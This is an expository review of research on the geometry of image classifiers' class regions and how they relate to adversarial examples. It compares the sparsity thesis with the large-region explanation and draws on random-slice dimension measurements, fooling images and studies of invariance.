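Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy small "pockets" scattered throughout a large region of correctly classified inputs. These examples would be extremely improbable yet lie near virtually every test image, much as rational numbers lie near every real number. The sparsity thesis instead holds that the correct region is small and surrounded by errors.

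Testing with random noise can distinguish the two pictures. If the correct region were narrow in every direction, a random step as long as a successful attack would usually change the label. Szegedy and colleagues found that it seldom does. This is evidence against a small island, but not against specks or a boundary that is close in only a few directions.

Tanay and Griffin object that the comparison with rational numbers lacks a mechanism. One can define a classifier that labels positive irrational numbers "+" and positive rational numbers "−", but nothing in training suggests that a network would learn such a rule. The comparison also can't hold literally for a network whose scores vary continuously. If one class scores higher than all others at some point, it also does so throughout a small neighbourhood of that point, so errors can't be dense there.

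Experiments have found broad areas of error rather than small pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the direction of an attack and saw the wrong label persist over a wide range of distances. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) summarises two more studies. One used noise to probe the space around adversarial examples and found that they occupy large regions. The other estimated that they span a contiguous space of about 25 dimensions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* reports flat boundaries near photographs, which also look unlike pockets.

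*Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) nevertheless revived the idea and proposed a mechanism. Many networks divide image space into a huge number of pieces and act as a linear function on each. According to the paper, tiny pieces lie near every image, and the loss hardly constrains the functions on them because a random point almost never lands there. But a network's scores can't jump where two pieces meet. The size of a piece therefore explains little by itself, because a tiny piece can change a label only if the scores are very steep inside it or the image was already close to a boundary between classes.

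### What the learned region leaves out

In the final step of the argument, attacks and ordinary variation both move images across the same nearby edge. However, ordinary variation moves images much farther. Raising every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.1 brightens it without hiding what it shows, and moves it by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is more than three times the farthest an attack can move it within the 8/255 limit. A network could be perfectly robust within that limit and still fail on the brighter photograph.

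Galloway and colleagues added a constant to every pixel, which mostly changes the background colour, and found that two well-known adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to this change than undefended or well-regularised ones. Adversarially trained networks also do poorly on fogged images. Both results suggest that a class region can grow thicker around each photograph and still miss recognisable images further away.

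The sparsity thesis is therefore strongest as a relative claim that the learned region omits much of the natural class set, even if it also includes many images from outside it. A cat region could be enormous because it includes many images of static, yet still leave out cats in fog or cats with a few altered pixels. A region has low recall if it misses many of the images that belong to the class, and low precision if many of its members don't belong. Goodfellow and colleagues apply these terms to single units, saying that linear units have high recall but may have low precision because they respond too strongly to unfamiliar inputs, while RBF units have higher precision but lower recall.

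Arguments from volume cannot refute the relative version, but part of it is true by definition, because every adversarial example is an omission of this kind. The thesis can explain brittleness only if it also accounts for why such omissions occur near almost every photograph, and why the same gap in the training data should also cause errors on fogged photographs.

Labels alone also can't show whether the cat region is too small or another class's region is too large, because every cat image outside the cat region lies inside another class's region. Confident regions can show the difference, because an image may leave one without entering another. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a single gradient step, it mislabelled 87.15% of the images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Most of those images had evidently entered another class's confident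 region, so an account based only on class regions omitting images would be incomplete.

### Predictions to check

The original thesis, its relative version and the large-region explanation predict different results for attacks and for generalisation.

| Test | Regions are too small | Regions omit much of the natural class | Confident regions are too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare ordinary and robust networks | Robust networks have larger confident regions | Robust networks include more recognisable images, whatever their total size | Robust networks have smaller confident regions |
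| Compare classes within one network | Images in smaller regions are easier to attack | Volume is a poor guide | Classes with larger confident regions are easier to reach as wrong answers |
| Follow an image as an attack moves it | It enters space where no class is confident | Either outcome is possible | It soon enters a confident wrong region |
| Add a class for static | Object classes become more brittle | Little changes | Object classes become harder to reach |
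| Raise the image resolution | Brittleness grows as classes fill a smaller share of the space | Brittleness grows only if more recognisable images fall outside | Brittleness grows only if wrong regions come closer |
| Test on fog or a new camera | Errors rise and fall with vulnerability to attacks | Errors occur where training lacked that variation, and adding it helps | No clear prediction |

Salvatore and colleagues, who propose the large-region explanation, compared the dimension of confident regions with robust accuracy in 18 networks. Other researchers have measured class regions along random slices of image space.

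The evidence on resolution is mixed so far. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that smaller changes were enough to fool networks as resolution rose, although each class remained concentrated in a tiny part of the space. They doubt that high-dimensional geometry alone can explain this. Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, trained a linear classifier on each version, and measured the L2 change needed to make 99% of the test digits fail. The required change rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image's side length, so the average change per pixel stayed almost the same and looked no fainter to a person. The enlarged digits must fill a far smaller fraction of their image space than the originals did, yet the classifier became no easier to fool.

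## Measuring class regions with random slices of image space

Random static can miss even a nearby region where the network is confident, so Fort and colleagues search for the region instead of sampling. They search within a random slice of image space and find how many dimensions the slice needs to contain an image that the network confidently assigns to the class. The fewer dimensions it needs, the higher the region's effective dimension.

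### The search

To measure the "cat" region of a CIFAR-10 network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pick a training photograph X_0 from another class, such as a dog.
2. Draw d random directions v_1 to v_d in image space, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. Each direction is a pattern of pixel changes that looks like static.
3. Consider only images of the form X = X_0 + θ_1 v_1 + … + θ_d v_d. These images form a flat d-dimensional slice through the photograph.
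4. Set every θ to zero, which gives the photograph itself, and adjust the θs by gradient descent to lower the loss for "cat". The network's own parameters stay fixed.
5. Record the "cat" probability at the end of the search. Do this ten times for each value of d, with a new photograph and new directions each time.
6. Fit an S-shaped curve to the recorded probabilities and read off d*, the number of dimensions at which the curve crosses 50%.

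The region's effective dimension is then 3,072 − d*. With one direction, the search can only add or subtract a single pattern of random noise, and it usually reaches only a low class probability. With all 3,072 directions, it can reach any image. Fort's team doesn't state a limit on the size of the θs or a rule that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so some of the images found may lie outside the cube.

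The measurement is fairly stable. Retraining the network from a new random start gave consistent values of d*, and drawing the starting images from other distributions had no effect. Directions that each change a single pixel require somewhat larger slices, but the difference disappears once each direction mixes a few pixels. The same search can measure the boundaries between classes if it targets equal probabilities for several classes instead of a high probability for one.

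### Why the dimensions have to add up

Two lines drawn at random on a sheet of paper will cross if they are long enough. In a room, two random lines almost always miss each other, but a line and a plane almost always meet. In general, two flat sets with d and n dimensions meet in D-dimensional space if d + n is at least D, barring special cases such as parallel lines.

A flat n-dimensional set consists of the points that satisfy D − n linear equations, and a point in the slice has d adjustable numbers. The equations therefore generally have a solution in the slice if d is at least D − n, and generally have none if d is smaller. A flat set with 3,000 dimensions in the CIFAR-10 cube corresponds to 72 equations, so a random slice generally needs at least 72 dimensions to meet it. If the slice is too small, the gap between the two sets is proportional to √(D − d − n), which Fort and colleagues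 confirmed on randomly generated flat sets.

Confident regions are neither flat nor endless. To deal with them, Fort's team uses a theorem that the mathematician Yehoram Gordon published in 1988, known as "escape through a mesh". The slice contains the whole straight line from X_0 through any of its points, so whether it meets the region depends only on the directions in which the region lies. If w is the Gaussian width of the region's projection onto a unit sphere around X_0, Gordon's theorem gives, to a close approximation,

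P(slice misses) ≥ 1 − 3.5 · exp( −(√(D − d) − w)² / 18 )

whenever w is less than √(D − d). A slice almost always misses if w² is far below D − d. So if slices of d dimensions reliably hit the region, w² can't be far below D − d. D − d* therefore serves as an estimate of w², the effective dimension.

The theorem guarantees when a slice will miss a class region, but not when it will hit one. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021), which applies the same idea to the space of a network's parameters, concludes only that a large enough slice will hit the set's convex hull, which is the set with its hollows and gaps filled in. A slice could therefore pass between two pieces of a cat region without touching either. Gradient descent can also fail to find a cat image that the slice contains. Both effects raise d*, so D − d* is best read as a lower bound.

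The constants in the formula also make its bound loose. If half of all 72-dimensional slices hit a region, the formula guarantees a squared width of only about 2,390, not 3,000. Getting a value near 3,000 requires treating the change from misses to hits as sharp. The conclusion that a region extends in thousands of directions still holds, but a difference of 20 dimensions between two networks reflects a difference in how hard the search was.

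### Large regions in ordinary networks

The main test network was a ResNet20, a common 20-layer design, with over 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its confident region for each of the ten classes had more than 3,000 effective dimensions out of 3,072. Adding a combination of fewer than 72 random patterns of static to a photograph was therefore enough to make the network confidently assign it to any other class. Fort and colleagues also found very high-dimensional regions in networks of other designs and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

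These results are strong evidence against the original sparsity thesis, at least if "small" means low-dimensional. The confident regions extend in nearly every direction rather than forming thin sheets around the training data. Ordinary networks have such regions and still have a robust accuracy of about 0%, so having them does not make a network robust.

The comparisons between networks give more support to the relative version of the thesis, which holds that the learned region omits much of the natural class set. Fort's team trained networks on 250, 500, 1,500, 5,000, 15,000 and 50,000 photographs, until each network labelled all its training photographs correctly. The effective dimension rose with the size of the training set for every class, from far below 3,072 to close to it. Adding randomly altered copies of the photographs raised it further. The team suggests that extra examples let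 the network join previously separate regions.

Training a ResNet20 on random labels had the opposite effect: its confident regions had a significantly lower dimension than those of a network trained on the true labels. A ResNet20 can memorise the training set even when all the labels are shuffled, but what it learns is useless for new photographs.

Wider networks, which have more neurons in each layer, were more accurate and had higher-dimensional regions. (One sentence in the paper's appendix states the reverse, but the figures show the dimension rising with width.) In the first rounds of training, the dimension depended mostly on the network's random starting parameters. In the next stage, even images with a probability of 25% were hard to find, and after that the regions grew until the end of training. Fort and colleagues leave the cause of this pattern open.

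They also compared dimension with robustness to ordinary corruption, using networks of 11 widths, each trained from 15 random starts. One test added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every coordinate, which moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.8, farther than any attack within the 8/255 limit. Because the slice searches took a lot of computation, this comparison covered only two of the ten classes. The other test used the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. In both tests, networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust.

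Ensembles were the exception. An ensemble averages the probabilities that several separately trained networks assign to the same image, which usually improves accuracy. Here it lowered the effective dimension, and larger ensembles lowered it further. Fort's team explains this by counting equations again. If each network's cat region imposes 50 conditions on an image, and the regions of different networks point in unrelated directions, an image that satisfies three networks at once has to meet 150 conditions. Consistent with this, d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks for small ensembles.

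### Reach into the wrong images

Except for ensembles, better networks had larger confident regions. Under the relative sparsity thesis, this would be because a good network's cat region includes many images that people recognise as cats but that a poor network's region leaves out.

But the slices contain hardly any images of cats. Every image in a slice is a photograph of something else, such as a dog, with static-like patterns added. A person still sees the dog if the patterns are faint, but sees only static if they are strong. Cat photographs have about 20 dimensions by the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, so a random slice would need about 3,050 dimensions to contain one. When the search succeeds with fewer than 72 dimensions, it has found an image that the network misclassifies as a cat. The effective dimension therefore measures how far the cat region extends over images that aren't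 cats, and it could rise even if the region gained no images of real cats.

The search also measures how hard it is to enter the region from outside, whereas the sparsity thesis concerns how hard it is to leave. These two quantities can move in opposite directions. If the cat region extends further towards a dog photograph, it becomes easier to enter from that photograph, and a smaller change moves the photograph out of the dog region.

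Distance matters as well, because the effective dimension is an angular size. The moon and the sun look equally large from the earth, although one of them is 400 times as wide. Similarly, a small region near the starting image can have the same effective dimension as a large one farther away. A ball is the simplest case. Let r be its radius and L the distance from the starting image to its centre. A random d-dimensional slice passes the centre at a distance of about L√((D − d)/D), and it hits the ball if that distance is at most r. The effective dimension is therefore about

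D · (r / L)²

For a ball of radius 5 in a space of 3,072 dimensions, this gives a dimension of 768 if the starting image is 5 away from the surface, 2,133 if it is 1 away, and 2,953 if it is 0.1 away. (The calculation ignores the walls of the cube.) Enlarging the ball also raises the dimension. If the starting image stays 1 away from the surface, increasing the radius from 5 to 100 raises it from 2,133 to 3,011. A value above 3,000 can therefore mean that a region is very large, close to the starting image, or both. Averaging over many starting photographs doesn't remove the ambiguity, since a region could have an arm extending towards each of them.

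In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) searched random slices of image space for the nearest point that a classifier labels differently from the original image. They proved that if the boundary is nearly flat, this point is about √(D/d) times as far from the image as the nearest such point in the whole space, where D is the number of dimensions in the space and d is the number in the slice. They tested the formula on four networks, with 1,000 images for each. For slices with one hundredth of the dimensions (about 31 for CIFAR-10), the formula predicts a factor of 10. The measured distances were 10% above the prediction for a small CIFAR-10 network and 4% above it for two ImageNet networks.

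If the nearest boundary is 0.1 away from a CIFAR-10 photograph, a search along 31 random directions will typically find a wrong label at a distance of about 1.1. By the same formula, a search that can travel at most a distance R needs about D(ρ/R)² dimensions, where ρ is the distance to the boundary. Halving ρ cuts the number of dimensions to a quarter. The formula doesn't include the total size of the region beyond the boundary. It also doesn't match Fort's procedure exactly, because Fawzi and colleagues accepted any wrong label, whereas Fort's team required a particular class with a probability of 50%.

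Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found the same pattern for attacks with a fixed limit. They confined projected-gradient attacks to random slices, using networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If ε is the limit on the change, the success rate depended almost entirely on one number:

- ε · √(d/D) for an L2 limit
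- ε · d/D for an L-infinity limit

An attack that may change a random tenth of the coordinates by up to 8/255 thus works about as well as one that may change all of them by up to 0.8/255. Godfrey and colleagues derived both rules from a linear classifier with two classes. We would therefore expect attacks in low-dimensional slices to succeed against any nearly linear classifier whose boundary lies close to the photographs, even if each class fills half of the space. Their success alone is weak evidence of how large the class regions are.

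### What the comparisons between networks support

If better networks have higher-dimensional cat regions because those regions come closer to images of dogs, the higher dimension would indicate vulnerability to attack, which would be a problem for the relative thesis. Fort's team tested robustness to noise and corruptions, not attacks, so its results can't settle this. Among networks that differ widely in robust accuracy, Salvatore and colleagues found the opposite relation, with lower-dimensional confident regions in the more robust networks.

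Some of the differences may come from how far apart a network's scores are, which affects the size of its confident regions but not its labels. This could partly explain why the regions grow late in training and shrink in ensembles. For example, if one network gives an image a "cat" probability of 90% and two others give it 5%, the average is 33%, and the image falls outside the ensemble's 50% region. Rescaling every network's scores to the same average confidence before the search would help separate this effect from other causes.

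The networks in the corruption comparison differed mainly in width, and the wider ones were more accurate and had higher-dimensional regions. Width could therefore have caused both the higher-dimensional regions and the better robustness, with no direct link between them. A fairer comparison would hold width and clean accuracy fixed, but that would leave much less variation to study.

The experiment with random labels is more informative because it changed only the labels and kept the same network design and training photographs. It shows that a network forced to memorise has regions that are harder to reach. But it can't show that these regions leave out too much of the natural class set, because a randomly assembled class has no such set. Ensembling improves accuracy while shrinking the regions, so large confident regions are not necessary for good generalisation.

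Among single networks with ordinary training, those that generalise better consistently have confident regions that a random search reaches more easily. This pattern fits the idea that more and better data lead a network to learn broad rules instead of isolated pockets around memorised photographs. It gives the relative sparsity thesis some indirect support for noisy and corrupted photographs, but almost none for adversarial examples.

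### Geometry inside the network

Other researchers have looked for a link between generalisation and the geometry of the network's internal features, which is much easier to measure. An image's features are the outputs of the layer just before the class scores. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, they are 2,048 numbers. Each image is a point in this feature space, and the images of a class form a cloud.

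Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, asked whether the shape of these clouds predicts how well a network's features will serve for new classes. They compare such measurements to blood pressure, which doctors used to predict illness before they understood the mechanism. Their measurements start from a question much like Fort's: onto how few random dimensions can one project the clouds and still separate them with a flat boundary at least half of the time? The answer, N_crit, obeys the formula

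N_crit = P · D_eff / ( Ψ_eff · (1 + 1/R_eff²) )

Here P is the number of classes, and D_eff is the number of directions in which the clouds vary, weighted towards the points that matter for telling classes apart. R_eff is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre. Ψ_eff, called utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has reduced the variation within the clouds without making the classes easier to separate.

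Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, using four learning rates, four weight decay strengths, three random starts and two training algorithms. All reached over 99% accuracy on the training set and between 88% and 95% on the test set. To measure how well the features transferred, the team froze each network and trained only a new linear classifier on top, for the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks with nearly the same CIFAR-10 accuracy differed a lot in accuracy on the new classes. Across designs, higher D_eff and Ψ_eff were associated with better transfer, while CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted it only weakly and inconsistently.

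The second test used 20 published ImageNet designs, each available with an older set of parameters and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. Chou's team predicted that whichever set had clearly higher D_eff and Ψ_eff would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. For one design, RegNet_Y 1.6GF, the newer parameters raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.95% to 80.88%, but D_eff fell from 11.06 to 8.60 and accuracy on aircraft fell from 42.75% to 25.86%.

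The two measures gave a clear prediction for 14 designs, and those predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73.02%). The paper's text counts 15 designs, but its table lists 14, which fits 126 comparisons at nine per design. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37.22% of the time. That figure matches 67 of 180 comparisons, which would cover all 20 designs, so the two percentages appear to cover different comparisons. On the 126 comparisons alone, choosing by ImageNet accuracy did slightly worse, with about 40 right.

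However, the geometric prediction favoured the older parameters for 13 of the 14 designs. Always choosing the older parameters would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), only seven fewer than the geometric prediction. Eight of the 14 designs belong to a single family, RegNet, and for the largest network in the table the prediction was right on only one of nine datasets. Several other geometric measures did about as well, with success rates between 62% and 76%. The controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 are therefore the stronger evidence.

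The result most relevant to brittleness comes from Chou and colleagues' tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, including fogged, noisy and pixelated ones. On these images, the link between compressed clouds and poor performance disappeared. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though it did not always work. So this kind of geometry helps to predict how well features will suit new classes, but not how well a network will recognise familiar classes in corrupted images.

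### Compact in features, vast in image space

Networks with more compressed classes transferred less well, but this does not necessarily support the sparsity thesis, because a class can be compact in feature space and still occupy an enormous region of image space.

Neural collapse is the extreme case of compression. Late in training, the features of all training photographs in a class become nearly identical. Researchers measure this by comparing the variation in features within classes with the variation between them. A completely collapsed network would produce the same features for all 5,000 cat photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set.

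The set of images that produce those features can still be huge. If a linear map takes ImageNet's 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features, the images that share the same features form a flat set of at least 148,480 dimensions. Real networks aren't linear, but they also discard most of the information in an image, and nothing in the training loss prevents them from mapping static to the same point as photographs of cats. Neural collapse describes the features of photographs, but the size of a confident region depends on every image the network would confidently classify as a cat. A collapsed class could therefore have a confident region with more than 3,000 effective dimensions.

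The evidence on collapse and generalisation is mixed. Chou and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with low-dimensional features in the final layers were more accurate on ordinary test images, and other work in which collapse carried over to new classes when the training set had enough classes and examples. They also note that untrained networks have very high-dimensional clouds and generalise poorly. High dimension seems to help only among networks that have already learned to separate their classes.

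*Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (Jamroż and Kurdziel, 2023) connects the shape of classes in feature space with distances in image space. The study fitted statistical models to the features of each class in two sizes of ResNet, using CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The classes fell into two groups. In one, the features of a class formed a fairly simple cloud. In the other, they appeared to form several compact clusters with gaps between them, although the class as a whole was no more compact. The split appeared only in the later layers, and not at all in a network with a plainer design.

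Examples from the clustered classes were harder to learn from the rest of the data, and the networks memorised them more. They were also less robust. Jamroż and Kurdziel used randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The method can certify a distance within which the vote will almost certainly not change, and this distance dropped abruptly at the transition to the clustered classes. Their explanation is that a slight change to an image may be enough to move its features out of a compact cluster, which resembles the sparsity thesis on a smaller scale.

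The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly. The smoothed classifiers were separate networks that had not been trained on the images whose distances they certified. Clustered classes probably contain more unusual subtypes, such as a rare breed or an odd viewpoint, and any network does worse on subtypes that are rare in its training data. Scarce examples could therefore produce both the clusters and the short certified distances, even if the class's region in image space were very large.

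## The opposite explanation, that class regions are too large

The idea that class regions are too large is almost as old as the study of adversarial examples. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) suggested that a classifier may give a class a much larger region than its training images occupy. An image could then be far from every photograph and still lie deep inside a class region, where the network is confident. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues used this idea to explain adversarial examples and reported measurements on 18 networks. The measurements are striking, but they depend heavily on how the team collected its images.

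### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to produce "fooling images". Their program altered images at random, ran them through a trained network, and kept the image to which the network had assigned the highest probability so far for each class. One version mutated each pixel separately, and the other mutated a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

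A network trained on handwritten digits gave static-like images a probability of 99.99% within 50 generations. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median probability across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although the program had passed 99% for 45 of them. Patterned images fooled AlexNet more easily, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

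Many of the patterned images contained something typical of their class, such as orange on blue for "starfish" or red stitching on white for "baseball". When the team erased some copies of a repeated pattern, the class probability often dropped a little, so each copy apparently added evidence. Some of the images also fooled other networks. A second ImageNet network of the same design gave 64.4% of the images the same label, but only 6.1% received a probability of at least 99% from both networks. When the team averaged three networks of different designs, 231 classes still had fooling images with probabilities above 90%.

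These results show that confident regions extend far beyond anything people recognise. They provide little evidence of how close those regions come to photographs, because the program could change an image by any amount. Galloway and colleagues suggest that such images can be found almost everywhere away from the training data. Their searches don't establish this claim because they started from only one kind of faint noise, but Salvatore's team later tested the idea from a million random starting points.

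### Confident labels from a few pixels

A network can also classify a real photograph confidently after most of its pixels are masked. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues repeatedly masked the pixel that mattered least to a network's confidence, until just enough pixels remained to keep that confidence at a set level. CIFAR-10 networks needed fewer than 5% of the pixels on average, or about 50 of 1,024, to reach 99% confidence. An ImageNet network needed 9.1% to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels were often at the edge of the picture. In one photograph of a pizza, the remaining pixels traced the plate and the table behind it.

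One CIFAR-10 network labelled 92.52% of complete test images correctly and 92.48% of images reduced to their best 5% of pixels. It did no better than chance with a random 5%. Four people labelled 100 of the reduced images and got 19.2% right on average, compared with about 94% for complete images. Carter's team also found this overinterpretation in an adversarially trained network.

Carter and colleagues replaced the other 95% of the pixels with the average colour, so each test covers a single image. It doesn't show that those pixels can take any values, which would give the class region thousands of free directions. New networks trained only on the reduced images were almost as accurate as the originals, which the team takes as evidence of real statistical patterns in the dataset. But the first network's predicted class determined which pixels stayed, so the selection itself may have revealed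 the class.

Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed for the same confidence, which fits Fort and colleagues' finding that ensembles have lower-dimensional confident regions. Deleting a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing had the same effect. It also lowered one network's accuracy on clean images from 92.52% to 91.02%, but raised its accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C from 69.44% to 75.46%. Needing more pixels may make networks more robust to corruption, but deleting pixels is itself a form of corruption, so the improvement may simply come from training on corrupted images.

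### Changes that the network ignores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for large changes to an image that leave a network's output exactly the same. They built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values. The first 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest play no part in the classification. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to that of a standard 18-layer network.

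To make a test image, the team combined the class scores from one photograph with the rest of the network's output from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of the first. The team could give almost any picture any set of 1,000 class probabilities this way. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary 152-layer network, whose scores matched approximately.

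Fixing 1,000 scores for an input of 150,528 numbers leaves 149,528 free dimensions. Any procedure that reduces so many numbers to so few must treat a huge variety of images alike, as a person does when sorting pictures into 1,000 categories. The defect is therefore that the images a classifier treats alike include pictures of different things, not that the set of those images has high dimension.

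Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish two errors. A network is too sensitive if its label changes when the true class does not, and too invariant if its label stays the same when the true class changes. One image can show both errors. Suppose a network labels a dog photograph correctly but labels a slightly altered copy "cat". The network is too sensitive because the alteration changed its label but not the true class. It is also too invariant because it gives the altered dog photograph the same label as a photograph of a cat.

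*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist small changes are more vulnerable than undefended networks to changes that alter the true class but not the network's label. Some of these changes are within the size limit used in training. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same label to every image within that limit of a training image, including any that people would put in another class. An adversarially trained network's class regions can therefore be too large near photographs, even if its confident regions are smaller elsewhere.

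### A million images from static

Salvatore and colleagues wanted to measure how far confident regions, which they call "perceptual manifolds", extend through the whole cube. They sampled each region by starting from static and raising the probability of the class until it passed the threshold. Each step followed the gradient of ln p(c | x) with respect to the pixels, then reset any coordinate outside the cube to the nearest permitted value.

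The team collected up to a million images per class and computed their participation ratio and two-nearest-neighbour dimension. For comparison, it applied the same estimators to photographs of the class. The ordinary ImageNet network was a ResNet-50.

They also tested CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors and measures their similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A text such as "a photo of a cat" takes the place of a class, and its region contains all images whose similarity to the text is at least 0.6.

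| Model and images | D | Participation ratio, region | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-nearest-neighbour, region | Two-nearest-neighbour, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| Ordinary network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
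| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

Salvatore's team also gave CLIP the meaningless text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The region for this text had the same dimension, within statistical error, as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and images from both regions looked like static. The high dimensions of CLIP's regions therefore can't come from the richness of concepts like "bedroom".

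The CLIP threshold of 0.6, however, is so strict that it excludes ordinary photographs of the concept. Photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 to a matching text, hardly more than the 0.25 that static gets with no optimisation. The experiment shows that an optimiser can reach extreme CLIP scores from almost any starting image, but it doesn't show which images CLIP would assign to "bedroom" in normal use.

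From these results, Salvatore and colleagues infer an "exponential misalignment" between networks and people. They argue that because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the set of images a network calls a cat must be exponentially larger than the set people call a cat. A region that large must pass close to every photograph, which would explain adversarial examples. They conclude that networks can't become fully robust until their regions have dimensions as low as those of human categories.

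### Eighteen networks compared

If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional confident regions. Salvatore's team tested this on one ordinary and 17 hardened CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Both estimates of dimension fell clearly as robust accuracy rose. In the most robust networks, the average participation ratio was about 250 and the two-nearest-neighbour dimension about 150, still well above the values for photographs. On ImageNet, networks with at least 70% clean accuracy showed the same downward trend.

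Most images from these regions look like noise, even for fairly robust networks. But for one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the search turned static into a recognisable horse, dog and deer. These classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, among the lowest in the study. The paper also gives the dog class a two-nearest-neighbour dimension of 2,138. This is probably a misprint, because that value alone would raise the ten-class average above 200.

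A network can become much more robust without its class regions shrinking much. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog", and none of its images were recognisable. Its frog region was nearly as spread out as that of a network with no robust accuracy.

The second prediction was that lower-dimensional regions would be farther away. The squared distance from each starting image to the image where the search ended was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Searches for "truck" that started from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances, but the networks ranked in much the same order.

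A squared distance of 600 is a distance of 24.5, or fourteen times the longest change the 8/255 limit allows. Yet attacks within that limit fool even the best CIFAR-10 networks on more than a quarter of test images. The search doesn't look for the nearest confident image, so the distance to that image could be much shorter. But hardened networks assign a probability of only 60–70% even to correct labels on photographs, and it would be surprising if a slight change usually produced a wrong label with more than 90%. The altered images that still fool these networks probably lie outside every confident region. If so, the large-region explanation might account for the failures of ordinary networks, but not for those that remain after adversarial training.

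Adversarial training could also explain the correlation. Nearly all the hardened networks had some form of it, and it could have lowered the dimension and raised robust accuracy through separate mechanisms.

### How near an ellipsoid would be

Salvatore and colleagues model a confident region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in the cube, and estimate its distance from another random point.

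The difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. An ellipsoid with d dimensions has no extent in the other D − d, so these contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own d dimensions, the random point is about √(d/6) from the centre. The team replaces the ellipsoid with a ball whose radius R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, and counts only the part of that distance that lies outside the ball:

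E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

In the paper's numerical example, the radii are spread evenly between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. With 20 dimensions, the formula gives a squared distance of about 509, close to the 512 between two random points. With all 3,072 dimensions, the first term disappears and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, but the paper's text gives a squared distance of about 50.

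The text is right and the formula is inaccurate at this end. A ball of average radius sticks out beyond the ellipsoid in its short directions, so it comes too close to the random point. The exact nearest point of the ellipsoid has coordinates

y_i · r_i² / (r_i² + λ)

where the y_i are the coordinates of the random point measured from the centre, the r_i are the radii, and λ is the number that puts the result on the surface. For these radii λ is about 86, and the squared distance comes to about 52.

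With or without this correction, the full-dimensional ellipsoid is out of reach of the attacks it is meant to explain, although it is close compared with another random point. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, four times as far as the 8/255 limit allows an attacker to move an image. The uncorrected value of 11 corresponds to a distance of 3.3, which is still almost twice the maximum.

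The ellipsoid is also impossibly large, with a volume of about 10^275, while all of image space is a cube with a volume of 1. Salvatore's team chose the radii to match an estimate of the volume of an ordinary network's confident region. The estimate probably went wrong because it was made by fitting an ellipsoid to the spread of images in the cube. Fitting one in the same way to the entire cube gives a radius of 16 in every direction and a volume of about 10^234.

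A ball with the volume of the whole cube has a radius of 13.4 and, by the formula, lies about 9.2 from a random point. Ordinary networks are not robust at the usual limit, as they would be if their confident regions were compact and rounded. Those regions must therefore come close to photographs in some other way, for example through long, thin extensions or many separate pieces, which the ellipsoid model leaves out.

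### What the dimension of the samples measures

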